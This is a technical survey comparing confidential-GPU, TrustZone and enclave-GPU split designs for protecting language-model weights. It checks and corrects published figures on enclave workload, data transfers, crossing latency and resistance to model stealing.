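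In a profile of Qwen3.6-27B answering 128 prompts at once, vLLM sent six small tables to the GPU at every step, and each transfer took 1.39 milliseconds instead of 0.03. That adds about 8 milliseconds per step, and the time per token rose from 21.5 to 30.2 milliseconds. The estimated set-up time is a quarter of the 1.39 milliseconds, so the rest was probably queuing.

Turning off the overlap raised the protected GPU's speed from 3,550 to 4,104 tokens per second. The unprotected GPU reached 4,522 with the overlap and 4,153 without it, so with the overlap off, protection reduced speed by about 1%. The rest of the remaining gap came from giving up the overlap. In a separate set of runs, also with 128 prompts at once, turning off the overlap recovered only about a fifth of the gap.

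Yin and Wang also moved the waiting to a separate CPU thread. With 512 prompts at once, this raised the speed from 5,026 to 5,518 tokens per second, against 6,020 without protection, which closed about half of the gap. They report closing up to 92% of the gap, but 92% is the new speed as a share of the unprotected speed.

Model loading improved far more. GPT-OSS-120B took 287 seconds to load into protected memory with the default software. Yin and Wang cut this to 8.4 seconds by spreading the copies over eight GPU workspaces prepared in advance. This is faster because each workspace gets its own share of the encrypted channels.

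These fixes will matter more as GPUs improve, because a faster GPU shortens the computation but not the copying time. The same software lost about 10% of its speed on the RTX Pro 6000 and 26% on the faster B300. A busy server with default settings can lose a quarter of its speed or more. NVIDIA advertises up to 98% of unprotected speed and says that models need no code changes, and both can be true of a favourable workload.

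Very large models need several GPUs. On B300 servers, Yin and Wang ran a protected virtual machine with two GPUs that exchanged data at 510 GB per second, so the link between GPUs is not the bottleneck. But software on the host sets up the network connecting the GPUs, and the attestation covers neither that software nor its routing tables. A company that treats the host as the attacker therefore has to trust both without attestation.

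### TZ-LLM: lending a phone's NPU to TrustZone

Phones have no confidential GPU, but TrustZone can control which devices may read its protected memory. TZ-LLM, by Wang and colleagues, uses this to run a whole language model in the enclave while the phone's NPU does the matrix arithmetic. The system has to share the NPU with ordinary apps and fit a model that takes up a large part of the phone's memory.

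Moving the NPU's complete driver into the enclave would add some 60,000 lines of code that the model's owner would have to trust, and switching between two full drivers took 32 milliseconds each time. Wang and colleagues left scheduling and power management in the ordinary driver and wrote a secure driver of about 1,000 lines that only starts jobs and receives their results. A protected job runs as follows:

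1. The enclave prepares the job in protected memory and places an empty stand-in for it in the ordinary driver's queue.
2. When the stand-in reaches the front, the ordinary driver hands over the NPU.
3. The secure driver blocks the rest of the phone from controlling the NPU, waits for any ordinary job to finish, and only then lets the NPU read protected memory.
4. It checks that the job is the next one due, so that a hostile operating system cannot replay or reorder jobs.
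5. The NPU runs the job, and the secure driver returns it to ordinary use.

TZ-LLM allocates protected memory only when a request arrives, and overlaps most of the resulting delay with the computation. A language model uses its weights in a fixed order, so the system can clear memory, read the weights from storage and decrypt them for later layers while the NPU works on earlier ones. If memory allows, it keeps the weights of the first layers after an answer so that the next request can start immediately. It releases memory in the reverse order of allocation, which keeps the protected region contiguous, as TrustZone requires.

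Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM with four models of 1.1 to 8 billion weights, stored in 8-bit form, on an Orange Pi board with a Rockchip processor and 16 GB of memory. Across three sets of realistic prompts, TZ-LLM produced the first token 5% to 28% later on average than an unprotected version that also loaded its weights from storage during the computation, and its decode was 1.3% to 4.9% slower. It cut the wait for the first token by 76% to 91% compared with a simple enclave version that used only the CPU and started from scratch for each request.

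Compared with an unprotected program that keeps the whole model in memory, TZ-LLM's overhead on the first token reached 8.5 times. For 512-token prompts it was 13% to 19%, because the longer computation masked the loading time. Keeping some weights in protected memory shortens the wait for short prompts but leaves less memory for other apps.

TZ-LLM decoded only 0.9% to 23% faster than the enclave's CPU alone. A split design would gain little decoding speed from an unprotected accelerator on this board, since TZ-LLM already decodes nearly as fast as the unprotected NPU. The overlap also works less well for mixture-of-experts models, because TZ-LLM loads all the weights, including those that an answer does not use. The ordinary operating system can still see the size of each block of weights and the duration of each NPU job, which may reveal the model's structure.

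### Who has a protected accelerator

NVIDIA opened the H100's protected mode to all customers in April 2024, according to *Confidential Compute*, a list of its technical posts. As of late 2026, NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* lists support on three chip generations, Hopper (which includes the H100), Blackwell and Rubin. The largest Rubin system protects 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs as a single unit.

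The same page lists three ways to use the protection. Two run the software in virtual machines or containers. The third, Confidential Bare-Metal, gives a model's owner a dedicated server to operate and verify, and prevents the company that houses the machine from reading what runs on it. NVIDIA launched this option on 21 October 2026, according to the Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (Sina, 2026), which also lists CoreWeave, Microsoft Azure, Nebius and Nscale among the cloud companies that support NVIDIA's protected mode.

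Some companies already sell services on this hardware. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, reported that the AI company Cohere added it to its hosted models in September 2026 at no extra charge. NVIDIA says Dell and SpaceXAI use Blackwell GPUs to protect proprietary weights on customers' premises. Designers of split models describe this same situation, but a split offers little to a customer willing to buy such a server.

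Designers who split models reply that most of their target devices contain no such chip. NVIDIA's protected GPUs are server and workstation products, and they need a CPU that supports protected virtual machines. Even the DGX Spark, a small desktop computer that NVIDIA sells for AI work, lacks the protected mode, according to a reply in the NVIDIA developer forum thread *Confidential computing support for DGX Spark / GB10*. Wang and colleagues note that phones also lack hardware for protected virtual machines. Companies and universities also own many older GPUs, and a masking scheme can use any of them.

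The reply is strongest for older servers that pair an SGX processor with an ordinary GPU. It is weaker for new personal computers because many of them have neither SGX nor a protected GPU.

Phones fall in between, since they have TrustZone and often an NPU. Wang and colleagues tested TZ-LLM on one chip and one operating system, but they also examined Qualcomm's open-source NPU driver and concluded that the same approach would work there. A phone maker would have to build TZ-LLM into the operating system and the enclave's software. A split design also needs a program inside TrustZone, but it can work without changes to the NPU's driver or the protected memory.

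## The methods compared on the same language model

In *CoreGuard*, Li and colleagues compared seven split designs on Qwen2-0.5B, Gemma2-2B, ChatGLM3-6B and Llama-3-8B. For each design they calculated the enclave share, transfer volume and number of crossings for a 128-token prompt and one output token. They also ran their fine-tuning attack against each design on four tasks. They did not time the designs because they expected the results to vary too much with the hardware.

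The table gives their results for Llama-3-8B, the largest of the four models. The accuracy column gives the stolen copy's average score over the four tasks, and the last column gives that average divided by the black-box level. One KB is 1,024 bytes.

| Method | Enclave share | Transfer volume (KB) | Crossings | Stolen copy's accuracy | Relative to black-box level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serdab | 2.91% | 1,024 | 2 | 56.6% | 9.25× |
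| DarkneTZ | 2.91% | 512 | 2 | 58.9% | 9.63× |
| SOTER | 20.02% | 282,000 | 90 | 55.9% | 9.13× |
| DTE | 46.50% | 1,024 | 2 | 7.6% | 1.24× |
| ShadowNet | 26.15% | 1,310,000 | 448 | 6.1% | 1.00× |
| TransLinkGuard | 0.27% | 636,000 | 155 | 6.8% | 1.10× |
| CoreGuard | 0.000246% | 20,500 | 5 | 7.1% | 1.16× |
| No protection | – | – | – | 61.5% | 10.05× |
| Black-box level | – | – | – | 6.1% | 1.00× |

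The results for the three smaller models follow much the same pattern.

| Method | Enclave share | Transfer volume (KB) | Crossings | Relative to black-box level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serdab | 2.98–3.41% | 224–1,024 | 2 | 7.3–10.3× |
| DarkneTZ | 2.98–3.41% | 112–512 | 2 | 7.4–10.6× |
| SOTER | 19.7–21.5% | 55,000–178,000 | 67–72 | 6.8–9.3× |
| DTE | 36.2–47.8% | 224–1,024 | 2 | 1.03–1.27× |
| ShadowNet | 28.2–31.8% | 275,000–1,020,000 | 336–364 | 0.98–1.44× |
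| TransLinkGuard | 0.39–0.93% | 142,000–591,000 | 115–135 | 0.94–1.35× |
| CoreGuard | 0.0004–0.0012% | 6,180–21,900 | 5 | 1.02–1.39× |

CoreGuard looks best on almost all of these figures. Readers can check most of the computation and data transfer figures using the sizes of the model's matrices. Several are wrong or were calculated using different rules for different designs.

### Whole layers and the scoring step

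One transformer layer of Llama-3-8B takes 55.8 billion of the model's 1.92 trillion operations, or 2.91%. Serdab and DarkneTZ each run one layer in the enclave, so 2.91% of the operations run there. DTE runs sixteen layers in the enclave, or 46.5% of the operations.

The total of 1.92 trillion includes 0.13 trillion for the final scoring layer. Li and colleagues evidently counted the scoring of all 128 positions in the prompt, but a model needs scores only at the last position to write the next token. If only that position is scored, one layer is 3.1% of the work and DTE's half of the layers is 50%.

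The effect is larger in small models, whose vocabularies are big compared with the rest of the network. In Qwen2-0.5B, the scoring layer accounts for about 28% of the operations. DTE therefore runs only 36% of the operations in the enclave, even though it runs half of the layers there, as in the other models.

The count for DarkneTZ has a related problem. The researchers say their version places the last transformer layer and everything after it in the enclave, which would include the scoring layer, but they leave that layer out of the count. If the enclave scored every position, DarkneTZ's share would be 9.9% on Llama-3-8B and about 31% on Qwen2-0.5B. If it scored only the last position, the share would hardly change. In both cases, the enclave would need another 525 MB for Llama-3-8B's scoring weights at one byte each, more than twice the size of the transformer layer itself.

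### Transfers at every linear layer

ShadowNet's transfer volume depends on the widths of the seven matrices in a layer.

| Matrix in a Llama-3-8B layer | Numbers out to the GPU, per token | Numbers back to the enclave, per token |
|---|---|---|
| Query | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Key | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Value | 4,096 | 1,024 |
| Attention output | 4,096 | 4,096 |
| Feed-forward input (two matrices) | 2 × 4,096 | 2 × 14,336 |
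| Feed-forward output | 14,336 | 4,096 |
| Total | 38,912 | 43,008 |

The two totals add up to 81,920 numbers per token. For 128 tokens at four bytes per number, that is 40,960 KB per layer and 1.31 million KB over 32 layers, as published.

This figure leaves out the random columns that ShadowNet hides among the real ones. With the 20% extra columns that Sun and colleagues used, the GPU would return about 8,600 more numbers per token and layer, raising the volume by about a tenth to 1.45 million KB. Without the extra columns, sharing round trips between matrices with the same input would lower the volume to 1.11 million KB.

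Li and colleagues probably calculated SOTER's 90 crossings as a fifth of ShadowNet's 448, without picking actual layers. They report 67 crossings for Qwen2-0.5B and ChatGLM3-6B, but the total would have to be even if each layer needs two. The volume of data transferred depends on which layers SOTER randomly picks, because a feed-forward matrix moves 9,216 KB and a key or value matrix only 2,560 KB. The published volume is 282,000 KB, while a fifth of ShadowNet's would be 262,000 KB.

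SOTER's rules would require more crossings than this. Shen and colleagues let the GPU run only steps whose output scales in proportion to their input, because the enclave must be able to undo the secret scale factor afterwards. The two normalisations, the softmax and the activation function in each Llama layer therefore have to run in the enclave. Four visits per layer make eight crossings, or 256 over the whole model. The number would be somewhat lower where a linear layer between two of these steps also runs in the enclave, because the two visits merge. SOTER's hidden test computations would increase the data transferred.

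CoreGuard's five crossings happen once per pass and carry 40,960 numbers per token, half of what ShadowNet moves in a single layer. For 128 tokens at four bytes per number, that is 20,480 KB. TransLinkGuard repeats the same exchange 31 times, for a total of about 635,000 KB. CoreGuard moves 64 times less data than ShadowNet and 31 times less than TransLinkGuard. The CoreGuard paper describes its transfers as nearly two orders of magnitude lower than both, which is roughly right for ShadowNet but overstates the difference from TransLinkGuard.

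### Different byte sizes in the same table

Assuming four bytes per number reproduces the ShadowNet and CoreGuard figures. At that size, one set of activations for 128 tokens, which holds 128 × 4,096 numbers, takes up 2,048 KB. But the published volume is 1,024 KB for Serdab and DTE and 512 KB for DarkneTZ, and the same pattern holds for the other three models.

Li and colleagues most likely used one byte per number in these rows, and counted one set of activations for DarkneTZ and two for Serdab and DTE. At four bytes per number, each of the three designs would move between 2,048 KB, if a full set crosses in one direction only, and 4,096 KB, if it crosses in both.

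The number format affects the comparison between CoreGuard and DTE, which protect the same sixteen layers. According to the published figures, CoreGuard moves 20 times as much data as DTE, but with the same number format for both, it moves five to ten times as much. Only two of CoreGuard's five crossings carry padded numbers, so sending the other three in 16-bit format would cut its volume to about 14,800 KB.

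### TransLinkGuard's enclave share is 34 times too high

TransLinkGuard's 151 million operations on Llama-3-8B are 0.0079% of the model's 1.92 trillion. The published share is 0.27% because it was calculated from the 55.8 billion operations of a single transformer layer. The same error explains the figures for the other three models, whose shares should be 0.011% to 0.028%. In the earlier *TransLinkGuard* paper, Li and colleagues reported 0.0115% for Llama-2-7B, which is close to the corrected values.

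There is also a smaller mismatch, of 3%, in the figures for TransLinkGuard. Its operation count is 32 times CoreGuard's, based on one authorisation per layer, but its transfer volume and number of crossings are based on 31 authorisations.

CoreGuard's own count is 36,864 operations per token, twice the sum of the two widths, 14,336 and 4,096. The paper gives no breakdown, but the count is plausible. Adding the pad takes 14,336 operations, and removing the correction and adding the residual input take 4,096 each. That leaves 3.5 operations to normalise each of the 4,096 numbers, which is about what a simple normalisation needs.

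### ShadowNet's enclave share does not fit its design

ShadowNet's share of 26% is the hardest number to explain. Li and colleagues do not derive it, and the design that Sun and colleagues published gives the enclave far less to do. For each token and layer, the enclave has these jobs:

- It adds a pad to 38,912 input numbers.
- For each of 43,008 outputs, it subtracts a random column's result, divides by a scale factor and subtracts the prepared correction, which makes 129,024 operations.
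- It runs the normalisations, the activation function and the softmax.
- It computes attention's token-to-token products, because ShadowNet can disguise only matrices that stay fixed.

Padding and restoring account for 0.04% of the model's operations, the attention products for 0.45% with a 128-token prompt, and the remaining steps for less than 0.1%. The enclave's share should therefore be about 0.5%, roughly a fiftieth of the published 26%. The attention products would increase this share for longer prompts, but it would reach 26% only at about 7,500 tokens.

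Other readings of the design do not produce the number either. Having the enclave multiply the activations by the random columns, which ShadowNet leaves to the GPU, would add 19%. Sun and colleagues describe restoring the outputs as conceptually a matrix multiplication, but doing it that way for Llama-3-8B would take more than twice the operations of the whole model. Preparing the pad corrections takes 93%.

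The earlier comparison also has an unexplained row for ShadowNet. Li and colleagues report that ShadowNet does 27% to 38% of the computation in the enclave for five older models. For two of them, RoBERTa and GPT-2, the table lists 30.1%, although its operation counts imply 34.9%. ShadowNet's design does not support these figures, so they are not good evidence that it burdens the enclave with arithmetic.

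The 2024 version of *CoreGuard* also gives a range of 3.03% to 38.01% for the other methods' enclave shares. Those figures are the lowest and highest in the *TransLinkGuard* table, which covers different models. In *CoreGuard*'s new table, the shares range from 2.91% to 47.77%, excluding TransLinkGuard.

### Work that the counts leave out

The comparison leaves out the work of preparing the pad corrections. ShadowNet pads nearly every linear layer, so preparing for a 128-token prompt takes about 93% as many operations as running the model on it. TransLinkGuard pads the input of one large feed-forward matrix in each of 31 layers, which takes 24%. CoreGuard does this in only one layer, which takes 0.8%, still about 3,000 times the share in its published row.

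An enclave too small to hold the corrections has to load them from ordinary memory, which increases the transfer volume. For the 128-token prompt, this would add 688,000 KB to ShadowNet's published volume, an increase of about 50%. The published volumes of TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard would each increase by 10%, which is 2,048 KB for CoreGuard.

The next table compares the designs on Llama-3-8B, assuming four bytes per number for all of them. The ranges reflect choices that the published descriptions leave open, and the data volumes exclude loading the corrections.

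| Method | Enclave share while running | Enclave share of preparing pads | Transfer volume (KB) | Crossings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serdab | 3% | none | 2,048–4,096 | 2 |
| DarkneTZ | 3–10% | none | 2,048–4,096 | 2 |
| SOTER | about 20% | none, but test results once | at least 262,000 | 90–256 |
| DTE | 47–50% | none | 2,048–4,096 | 2 |
| ShadowNet | about 0.5% | 93% | 1.1–1.5 million | 256–448 |
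| TransLinkGuard | 0.008% | 24% | 635,000 | 155 |
| CoreGuard | 0.0002% | 0.8% | 20,480 | 5 |

*CoreGuard*'s main conclusion about computation and data transfer still holds after these corrections. Among the designs that leave nearly all the arithmetic to the GPU and still resisted the attack, CoreGuard needs by far the fewest transfers. Even compared with the leanest version of ShadowNet, it moves about 54 times less data in 51 times fewer crossings. DTE's position also holds, because running half the layers in the enclave takes a lot of computation under any reasonable way of counting.

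Comparing the methods on the same language model changes their ranking by enclave share. ShadowNet is among the designs that do little arithmetic in the enclave, far below SOTER and DTE. CoreGuard does even less than TransLinkGuard and ShadowNet, but all three shares are so small that the difference hardly matters unless the enclave also has to prepare the pads.

### What the stealing results can and cannot separate

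Li and colleagues calculated their headline figures by adding up the stolen copy's accuracy over all four models and all four tasks, then dividing by the same sum at the black-box level. Repeating this with their individual results reproduces most of the figures, but DarkneTZ comes to 8.77 times the black-box level, not 8.43, and DTE to 1.14, not 1.18. With the corrected figure, DTE protects the model slightly better than CoreGuard (1.17) instead of slightly worse.

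Neither order means much. On Llama-3-8B, the four strongest designs are within 1.5 percentage points of each other. CoreGuard's stolen copy answered 11.0% of the medical questions correctly and the black-box copy 10.5%, a difference of one answer on a test of 200 questions. The researchers also reported only the best run for each setting. Where they give the variation, it reaches four points for an unprotected model and is about half a point or less at the black-box level.

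Some stolen copies did worse than the black-box copy. On Llama-3-8B, this happened to TransLinkGuard's copy on two of the four tasks. This may be chance, or it may be because a scrambled matrix can be a worse starting point than random numbers. Sun and colleagues found that a small image classifier trained on top of ShadowNet's disguised weights learned more slowly than one that started from random weights in the same places.

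The black-box copies in this comparison got only 5% to 12% of the medical questions right, far less than guessing would, so they probably failed to give a usable answer most of the time. A model stolen from a design at 1.2 times this black-box level still barely works, so the difference between 1.0 and 1.4 matters less than it seems.

The gap between these designs and the other three is much larger. On Llama-3-8B, the copies taken from Serdab, DarkneTZ and SOTER were 91% to 96% as accurate as a copy taken from an unprotected model. On some tasks they were more accurate than the original model, because the thief had trained them for those tasks. The original answered 33% of the mathematics problems and 29% of the medical questions correctly, while the copy taken from Serdab answered 48% and 72.5% correctly.

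How badly the small whole-layer splits fail depends on how much data the attacker has. Li and colleagues' *TransLinkGuard* comparison used the same four tasks on Llama-2-7B, but gave the attacker less than 1% of the training data. The table shows the stolen copy's average accuracy as a percentage of the accuracy without protection.

| Method | Llama-2-7B, under 1% of the data | Llama-3-8B, all of the data |
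|---|---|---|
| DarkneTZ | 24% | 96% |
| SOTER | 27% | 91% |
| Serdab | 38% | 92% |
| ShadowNet | 80% (weights decoded first) | 10% (weights not decoded) |
| TransLinkGuard | 5% | 11% |
| Black-box level | 4% | 10% |

Hiding a single layer removed most of the model's usefulness to an attacker with little data, but almost none when the attacker had plenty. The models also differed, so the amount of data may not explain the whole change. It is still a plausible main cause, because an attacker with thousands of examples can retrain one missing layer when the other thirty-one are intact. A company that worries only about attackers with very few examples would judge these splits less harshly than *CoreGuard* does, though each split still left the attacker with at least six times the black-box accuracy.

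ShadowNet's result moves in the opposite direction, apparently because the attacker first decoded the disguised weights only in the Llama-2-7B test. Zhang and colleagues had also decoded them when they found ShadowNet weak on image networks. The 1.00 in the first table therefore shows only that the disguised weights are useless to an attacker who does not try to undo the disguise.

The results for TransLinkGuard and CoreGuard have the same limit. Li and colleagues did vary the attack on CoreGuard, using Qwen2-0.5B. They gave the attacker between 1% and 100% of the data, let it train either all the weights or only small adapters, and used victim models that the owner had customised for the same task or a different one. CoreGuard stayed close to the black-box level each time. They did not run these variations on the other designs or the larger models, and the attacker never tried to work out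 the secret order from the weights.

### What each design gives up

Serdab and DarkneTZ provide little protection. Each runs one of Llama-3-8B's layers in the enclave, which takes 56 billion operations for a 128-token prompt. This lowers the thief's average accuracy from 61.5% to 56.6% with Serdab and 58.9% with DarkneTZ. SOTER does seven times as much work in the enclave as Serdab and needs at least 45 times as many crossings between the enclave and the GPU, but lowers the accuracy only to 55.9%.

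DTE does more than twice as much work in the enclave as SOTER, but it removes nearly all of the thief's benefit, leaving him with an average accuracy of 7.6%. The difference in protection probably depends on more than the amount hidden, since DTE hides 16 complete layers and SOTER hides 45 scattered matrices. SOTER leaves most of every layer intact, so the thief can repair each gap using the working parts around it, whereas with DTE he has to rebuild half of the network from scratch.

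CoreGuard protects the same sixteen layers as DTE with almost no enclave arithmetic while the model is running, but it transfers more data. It avoids 893 billion enclave operations by moving an additional 16,000 to 18,000 KB, which is about 50 million operations avoided per extra KB. On most machines, that would be worthwhile even over a slow link. DTE keeps the weights themselves out of reach, while CoreGuard puts them on the GPU and hides only the order of their rows and columns.

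TransLinkGuard uses more transfers so that each layer can have its own secret order. Each additional authorisation adds 20,480 KB and five crossings. ShadowNet transfers about twice as much again, and needs almost four times as much preparation as TransLinkGuard, because it keeps the activations masked at every linear layer. This masking prevents the GPU from ever holding a layer's true output alongside its disguised weights. If a thief can decode those weights without the activations, he can largely recover the model, even though ShadowNet has the highest transfer overhead of the seven methods.

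## How enclave work and transfers turn into delay

Designers use operation counts, transfer volumes and enclave crossings to predict how long a user will wait. Li, Luo and colleagues compared CoreGuard with other designs by counts alone, and Li, Zhang and colleagues ranked designs in *TEESlice* by the share of computation each runs in the enclave. Published timings agree with the counts when two versions of one design run on one machine, but much less when the designs differ in how often they enter the enclave.

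### Enclave share and running time

Li, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the share of a network placed in the enclave predicts its running time. They ran three image networks on an SGX machine with Occlum, a software layer that lets ordinary programs run in an enclave. They moved more and more of each network into the enclave, starting with the last layers, the first layers, or the largest weights, and ran every setting ten times. Running time rose steadily with the enclave share in every case.

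That result justifies comparing a small split with a larger split of the same kind. When the enclave holds a block of layers at one end of the network, data crosses between the enclave and the GPU at a single point, so lengthening the block changes little besides the amount of arithmetic. The test gives no information about designs with very different numbers of crossings, such as DTE and ShadowNet.

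Calculating the slowdown from the enclave's share of the work also requires R, the ratio of GPU speed to enclave speed. The usual figure of 30 comes from Slalom. Li, Zhang and colleagues measured throughputs on their own desktop that give an R between about 27 and 76 for five networks. Much of that gap came from the enclave, since the same processor ran the networks 7 to 12 times faster outside it, where more memory and more cores were available. Phones can have much lower ratios. In their work on TZ-LLM, Wang and colleagues cite a test in which a Qualcomm NPU ran prefill 7.3 times faster than the best CPU code. On their own board, the NPU ran decode only 1.3 times faster than the CPU.

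The table applies the earlier formula, (1 − s) + R × s for an enclave share s, to designs running Llama-3-8B. The results are illustrative and cover only arithmetic, not data transfers.

| Design and enclave share | R = 1.3 (phone, decode) | R = 7.3 (phone, prefill) | R = 30 (usual assumption) | R = 76 (AlexNet on the desktop) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet, 0.5% | 1.0× | 1.0× | 1.1× | 1.4× |
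| Serdab and DarkneTZ, 2.91% | 1.0× | 1.2× | 1.8× | 3.2× |
| SOTER, 20% | 1.1× | 2.3× | 6.8× | 16× |
| DTE, 46.5% | 1.1× | 3.9× | 14.5× | 36× |

DTE seems impractical on the desktop, but it adds almost no delay to decode on a phone. The phone would also need protected memory for sixteen layers, about 3.5 GB at one byte per weight. *FlexServe* (2026) reports that Linux took 6.44 seconds to set aside 8 GB of contiguous memory on a 16 GB board that was already using half of its memory, compared with 0.56 seconds for ordinary memory. At that rate, DTE would need about 2.8 seconds before it could load its first layer. Keeping the memory reserved avoids the wait, but with 8 GB reserved for the secure side, a database on the same board slowed from 1,546 to 883 transactions per second.

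TEESlice's timings for ResNet18 can be used to check the formula. The GPU was about 37 times faster than the enclave, and the enclave did 3.8% to 5.3% of the computation, depending on the dataset. With these figures, the formula, which counts only arithmetic, gives a slowdown of 2.4 to 3.0 times compared with running the whole network on the GPU. The measured slowdown was 4.4 to 6.2 times, about twice as large. The difference is probably due to data transfer and the non-linear steps, which took more than half of TEESlice's running time.

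ShadowNet's delay is even further from what the formula predicts. Given the enclave's share of the work, the formula predicts almost no delay, but the four image networks that Sun and colleagues timed on a development board ran 61% to 221% slower.

### Prefill, decode and the price of a crossing

Li, Luo and colleagues estimate that ShadowNet spends 1.3 seconds per token on transfers, but that figure applies only to the prefill of a 128-token prompt. With a KV cache, copying takes about 10.5 milliseconds for each later token of Llama-3-8B at the same transfer rate of 1 GB per second.

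Each token after the first still needs all 448 crossings. Copying the data for one decode step takes 10.5 milliseconds, or about 23 microseconds per crossing. If a crossing takes longer than that, ShadowNet spends more of each decode step switching in and out of the enclave than copying data. In prefill the threshold is 128 times higher, at 3 milliseconds, so copying nearly always takes longer than switching.

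An SGX crossing takes one or two microseconds, half of a round trip, which is well below the threshold. *The Road to Trust* (2024) averaged 100,000 empty calls on a Xeon Platinum 8369B and reports 4.1 microseconds for a call into the enclave and back, and 3.5 for a call out and back. *Towards Efficiently Establishing Mutual Distrust Between Host Application and Enclave for SGX* (2020) reports 7,636 and 5,908 cycles on a desktop i7-10700F, or 2.6 and 2.0 microseconds. Software that imitates SGX on other processors is slower. NestedSGX, the system in *The Road to Trust*, runs SGX-style enclaves inside an AMD protected virtual machine and takes 12 microseconds for a call in. An earlier system of this type, vSGX, takes about 1,500.

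Measurements for TrustZone differ much more. *ReZone* (2022), a proposal to reduce the privileges of TrustZone's secure operating system, reports that a switch between the two states took 5.7 microseconds before its changes and 72.5 after. Amacher and Schiavoni (2019), in *On The Performance of ARM TrustZone*, measured 110 microseconds to enter the secure state and 47 to return on a Raspberry Pi 3B, a single-board computer with a slow processor. They started timing in an ordinary program, so their figures include the time spent passing through both operating systems, which may explain part of the difference.

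The next table applies these costs to one decode step of Llama-3-8B, again at 1 GB per second. The figures are calculated from the transfer counts, and nobody has timed these designs this way.

| Design | Copying in prefill, 128 tokens | Copying per later token | Crossings per later token: SGX on the Xeon | TrustZone at 5.7 µs | TrustZone on the Raspberry Pi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowNet | 1,340 ms | 10.5 ms | 0.9 ms | 2.6 ms | 35 ms |
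| TransLinkGuard | 650 ms | 5.1 ms | 0.3 ms | 0.9 ms | 12 ms |
| CoreGuard | 21 ms | 0.16 ms | 0.01 ms | 0.03 ms | 0.4 ms |

On the Raspberry Pi, ShadowNet's crossings take more than three times as long as its copying, and after about 30 tokens the decode transfers add up to more than prefill. On the Xeon, copying takes most of the transfer time throughout. Counting kilobytes therefore ranks the designs correctly on both machines, but gives an estimate of delay that is off by a factor of four on the Raspberry Pi.

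Even the figures in the Raspberry Pi column may be too low. Amacher and Schiavoni also report 1.31 milliseconds to run an empty function in a secure program that is already loaded. If each visit takes that long, ShadowNet's 224 visits would add nearly 300 milliseconds per token. The ShadowNet prototype took a similar time per visit, since protecting ResNet-44 added 51 milliseconds over 44 switches, or 1.2 milliseconds each, although that includes the enclave's own work. On a separate graphics card, every crossing may also involve setting up a copy, which takes about 330 microseconds on a protected B300.

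### The speed of the copy

The figure of 1 GB per second is as uncertain as the time a crossing takes. In the i7-10700F tests, the researchers passed a 64 MB buffer between ordinary memory and the enclave. Copying it in took 28 milliseconds, or 2.4 GB per second, and copying it out took 145.5, or less than 0.5 GB per second. A call that copied the buffer both ways took only 45.6 milliseconds. The output-only call was slow because Intel's development kit clears each new output buffer before use, with a loop that the compiler is told not to optimise.

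At those speeds, ShadowNet's 1.3 GB of prefill traffic would take 1.7 seconds with separate calls and under half a second with two-way buffers, for the same processor and counts.

Dividing the amount of data by bandwidth is still a reasonable way to estimate copying time. *HyperEnclave* (2022) describes an enclave system that passes data through an extra shared buffer. In its measurements, the added delay grew almost in proportion to the amount of data. At 16 KB, the extra copy lengthened an enclave call by 8% to 21%, depending on the direction. That size is close to the 23 KB that an average ShadowNet crossing carries during decode.

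### Shared memory, batches, precision and prompt length

A phone's CPU, GPU and NPU use the same memory chips, so activations do not have to travel over a link to a separate card. TrustZone's secure side can also read ordinary memory directly, and Amacher and Schiavoni found that it does so about as fast as it reads its own. A designer can pass the enclave a pointer to the data and have it add or remove the mask while reading, so copying does not need a separate step. This makes 1 GB per second a pessimistic assumption for a well-written phone implementation. The risk is that an attacker changes the data after the enclave checks it but before the enclave uses it. Intel's kit offers a similar option for SGX, with the same risk, and the i7-10700F study advises against using it.

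Small buffers increase the number of messages. OP-TEE, the open-source secure operating system that Amacher and Schiavoni used, set aside 1 MB for sharing data by default, and they could not allocate more than 3 MB for one secure program. ShadowNet's largest message for a 128-token prompt is about 7 MB. Sending its prefill traffic in 1 MB pieces would take roughly 1,300 messages instead of 448. Published crossing counts leave out this increase because they are calculated with no limit on message size.

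Serving several prompts at once divides the switching time among more tokens. Eight answers decoded together move eight times as much data in the same 448 crossings, so on the Raspberry Pi the switching time per token would fall from 35 to about 4 milliseconds. However, a phone with one user rarely has eight prompts waiting. Grouping calls within a single program can also help. One of the test programs in *ReZone* called the secure side 3,884 times per run and took 3.65 times as long as normal under the slower switches. Grouping its operations into 96 calls reduced that to 1.09 times. A masking design has less freedom to group calls because each linear layer needs the result of the previous one.

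Lower precision reduces the volume of data transferred without changing the number of crossings, so it lowers the threshold at which crossings dominate. With 16-bit numbers, ShadowNet's threshold in decode drops from 23 to about 12 microseconds. Padded data cannot shrink as far as plain activations, because the pad's whole-number arithmetic must have enough bits for the largest possible result. When the weights and activations are both 8-bit, a sum of 4,096 products can need 28 bits. Serdab or DTE could send one byte per number, while the masking designs would still need about four.

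Longer prompts make copying a larger part of the transfer delay, because the amount of data copied grows with the number of tokens while the number of crossings does not. They also increase the enclave's work in any design that computes attention's token-to-token products inside the enclave.

### SecureInfer: a four-layer LLaMA-2

*SecureInfer* reports token-by-token timings, which are rare for split designs. The experiments used a desktop with an Intel Core i9-14900KF processor and an RTX 4090, running a version of LLaMA-2 cut down to four transformer layers (the smallest standard version has 32). Each run processed one 300-token prompt and generated 50 tokens, with ten runs per configuration.

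| | GPU only | CPU only | Enclave only | SecureInfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to first token | 57 ms | 469 ms | 564 ms | 123 ms |
| Time between later tokens | 57 ms | 447 ms | 553 ms | 118 ms |
| Tokens per second | 17.4 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 8.4 |

SecureInfer was 4.7 times faster than the enclave alone and about half as fast as the GPU. In every configuration, later tokens took as long as the first, so the program apparently reprocessed the whole text at every step instead of using a KV cache. The test amounts to 50 prefill passes in a row and gives no evidence about decode, where the crossings matter most.

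The enclave timings are also doubtful. Intel had dropped SGX from its consumer Core chips before it released the i9-14900KF, so the enclave code probably ran in SGX's simulation mode, which imitates the enclave's instructions without protecting anything. Simulated crossings into and out of the enclave take less time than real ones, which would explain why the enclave was only 24% slower than the plain CPU, while TEESlice's older desktop showed a gap of 7 to 12 times.

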